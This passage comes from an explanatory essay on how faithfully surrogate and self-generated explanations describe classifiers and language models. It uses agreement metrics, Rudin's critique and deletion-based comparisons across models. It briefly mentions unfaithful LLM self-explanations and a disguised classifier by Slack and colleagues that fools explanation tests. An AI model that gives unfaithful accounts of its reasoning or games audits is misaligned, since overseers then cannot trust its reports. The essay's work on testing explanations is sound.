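The middle column shows that agreement alone can be misleading. With random importances, SURF's predictions still matched 97.5% of labels, although total variation was almost as high as for a completely random explanation. The random importances probably rescaled the scores without often changing which was highest. Published explanation methods also had high agreement despite very different total variations. ICE matched 98.9% of labels with a total variation of 0.628, while a sparse autoencoder matched 99.2% with a total variation of 0.195, the lowest of the seven methods tested.

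SURF passes the check, but it applies only to a network's last layer, where the real calculation is also a weighted sum. It still compares outputs, so it can't show which of two concepts the network uses when they always appear together.

### Is a partly wrong explanation worth having?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the model somewhere, and it is wrong about the model in those cases. If it matches for 90% of defendants, it misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and a defendant who receives it can't tell which group they are in.

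The premise is slightly too strong, because some surrogates provably match the original on every input in a chosen domain. The company can also withhold the explanation wherever the two models' labels differ, as it could with the autoencoder. But withholding those explanations doesn't make the other 90% correct. The tree that checks for "charged" misdescribes how the classifier makes its predictions, even though the two never disagree. Fidelity is an upper limit on the share of decisions a surrogate explains correctly, and the true share could be far lower.

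Defenders of surrogates can reply that an approximation only has to be good enough for a stated purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that their classifier of religious posts relied on words from the headers. The explanation didn't need to be exact, since a developer who suspects this can delete the headers and test the classifier again.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives some evidence for this reply. Hong and Roth asked language models yes-or-no questions and collected the models' explanations of their answers. Earlier research had found that such explanations can be unfaithful. They then changed each question, for example from whether all birds fly to whether some do, and had judges predict the model's new answer. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language-model judge and 15 for a stronger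 one. People also predicted better with explanations. Some of the gain may come from judges attempting more questions. Without explanations, the weaker judge got 40.5% right on one type of question, which is worse than guessing and suggests that unanswered questions counted as wrong.

A defendant, unlike a developer, can't rerun the classifier with a different record. The defendant needs to know the actual grounds of the decision, so an approximation that helps on average isn't enough. Rudin's advice to use a readable model is most convincing here. The drawback depends on how much accuracy is lost. Kumar and Ahuja say readable models often underperform opaque ones, while Rudin denies that there has to be a trade-off. The company can measure the difference on its own messages by training and testing a readable classifier.

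### Changing the input to both models

Editing a message distinguished the four billing rules, which no number of ordinary messages could do. The company can test its real classifier and surrogate the same way, by removing or rewriting one part of a message $x$ to get $x'$ and running both models on both versions. It then compares $f(x) - f(x')$ for the classifier with $g(x) - g(x')$ for the surrogate. To test a concept, the company can rewrite the message so that it no longer mentions a payment, which works even for a tree with no internal concepts.

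A simple agreement rate misleads here too, because most edits change neither model's label. Suppose the company makes 1,000 edits. Each model changes its label on 40 of them, but only 10 edits change both labels. The models respond alike on 940 edits, or 94%, but 930 of those are edits that change neither label. Of the 70 edits that change at least one label, only 10 change both.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ran a large comparison of this kind to test whether researchers can learn about closed language models by studying open ones. Their surrogates are therefore other language models rather than models fitted to imitate the target. Eleven models answered 3,270 true-or-false questions from BoolQ, each with a passage of text. The researchers recorded the log-odds, $\ln(p_{\text{true}}/p_{\text{false}})$, then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage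 and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's figures that a linear fit on the other's figures explains.

According to the paper's abstract, models that agree on an answer often disagree on the reasons for it. The median r² was 0.72 for the predictions, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words.

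Their further analysis complicates that sentence. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the r² of the predictions was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among those whose correct answer was true and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was false. Much of the original match came from both models giving high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones. This effect alone can produce a similar r². Suppose two models' log-odds average +2 on true statements and −2 on false ones, with a variance of 1 around each average, and the remaining variation is uncorrelated between the models. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the total variance is 5 and the covariance is 4, so r² is (4/5)², or 0.64, even though the models' log-odds are related only through the correct answer.

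A deletion compares a question with a shortened version of itself, so the shared answer mostly cancels out. The two r² figures therefore don't measure agreement on the same scale. When the researchers separated the questions by correct answer, the gap between them narrowed or reversed:

| Questions | r² of predictions | r² of deletion effects | Pairs with higher r² for predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
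| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is true | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is false | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is true, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
| Answer is false, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

The last two rows exaggerate the reversal. Keeping only questions that both models get right removes all log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and this narrower range lowers r² by itself. The results show that the prediction figure was inflated and that the deletion effects matched only in part, but not that models agree less on reasons than on answers.

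Repeated runs of the same closed model differed slightly, so even a perfect match would give an r² of only 0.91 for the noisiest pair. When the researchers shuffled one model's effects among parts of the prompt with the same role and the same answers, r² fell from 0.45 to 0.175. It stayed that high mainly because deleting the question itself pushes every model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage alone, r² was 0.40 without shuffling and 0.02 with it. The models therefore respond to much of the same evidence, but a large part of each model's response is specific to that model.

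Prediction r² was still good for choosing a surrogate, since pairs that scored high on it nearly always scored high on deletions. Within a pair, the match depended on the question. Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o relied most on the same sentence 82% of the time on the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most heavily on one sentence, and 47% of the time on the rest. Qwen's confidence did not predict where the two would match. Even on that third, Qwen was a poor guide to a closed model's errors when Qwen itself answered correctly, sharing the closed model's top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time.

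### What deletions and edits can miss

The third rule in the first table sends a message to billing if it contains either the word or the sign, so when a message contains both, removing one doesn't change the prediction. A test that deletes one part at a time would make both look irrelevant. Deleting pairs would reveal the rule, but a message with 20 parts has 190 pairs, and with larger combinations there are soon too many to test.

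Sometimes a classifier's reason is that the text lacks something. Chlenski and colleagues note that an answer of "false" often depends on what the passage doesn't mention, and deleting sentences can't trace that answer to any of them. To test for such a reason, the company would have to add text, for example a tracking number to a complaint that went to billing because it had none.

Edits can also produce inputs unlike anything the models normally receive. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for concepts partly for this reason. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it, or may disturb others, and the network's behaviour on the resulting unnatural activations may bear little relation to its usual behaviour. Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness with their disguised classifier. Rewriting a message by hand so that it still reads naturally takes longer but reduces this risk.

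When the explanation is text written by a language model, there may be no second model to run. A researcher can still change something irrelevant and see whether the stated reasons change. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models choose between two summaries with the same content, and changed only the labels that named the kind of program that had written each. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict didn't. It is hard to tell how much of this was new reasoning and how much was rewording, because the researchers compared the texts with an automatic similarity score and gave no confidence intervals. A model that justified every verdict with "this summary is clearer" would be stable under such changes, and the researchers call stability necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

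Two models can respond identically to every possible edit and still compute the answer differently. One might check for the word and then the sign, while the other looks up the combination in a table. An auditor who wants to know which parts of an application affected the decision can ignore this difference, but a researcher who plans to modify the network has to test for it by changing activations inside both models, as Ameisen and colleagues did. Finding similar internal signals can't replace that experiment. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, the open models' attention was distributed over the prompt in nearly the same way, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in how deletions shifted another's answer. It explained 20% of the variation in the size of the shift, ignoring direction.
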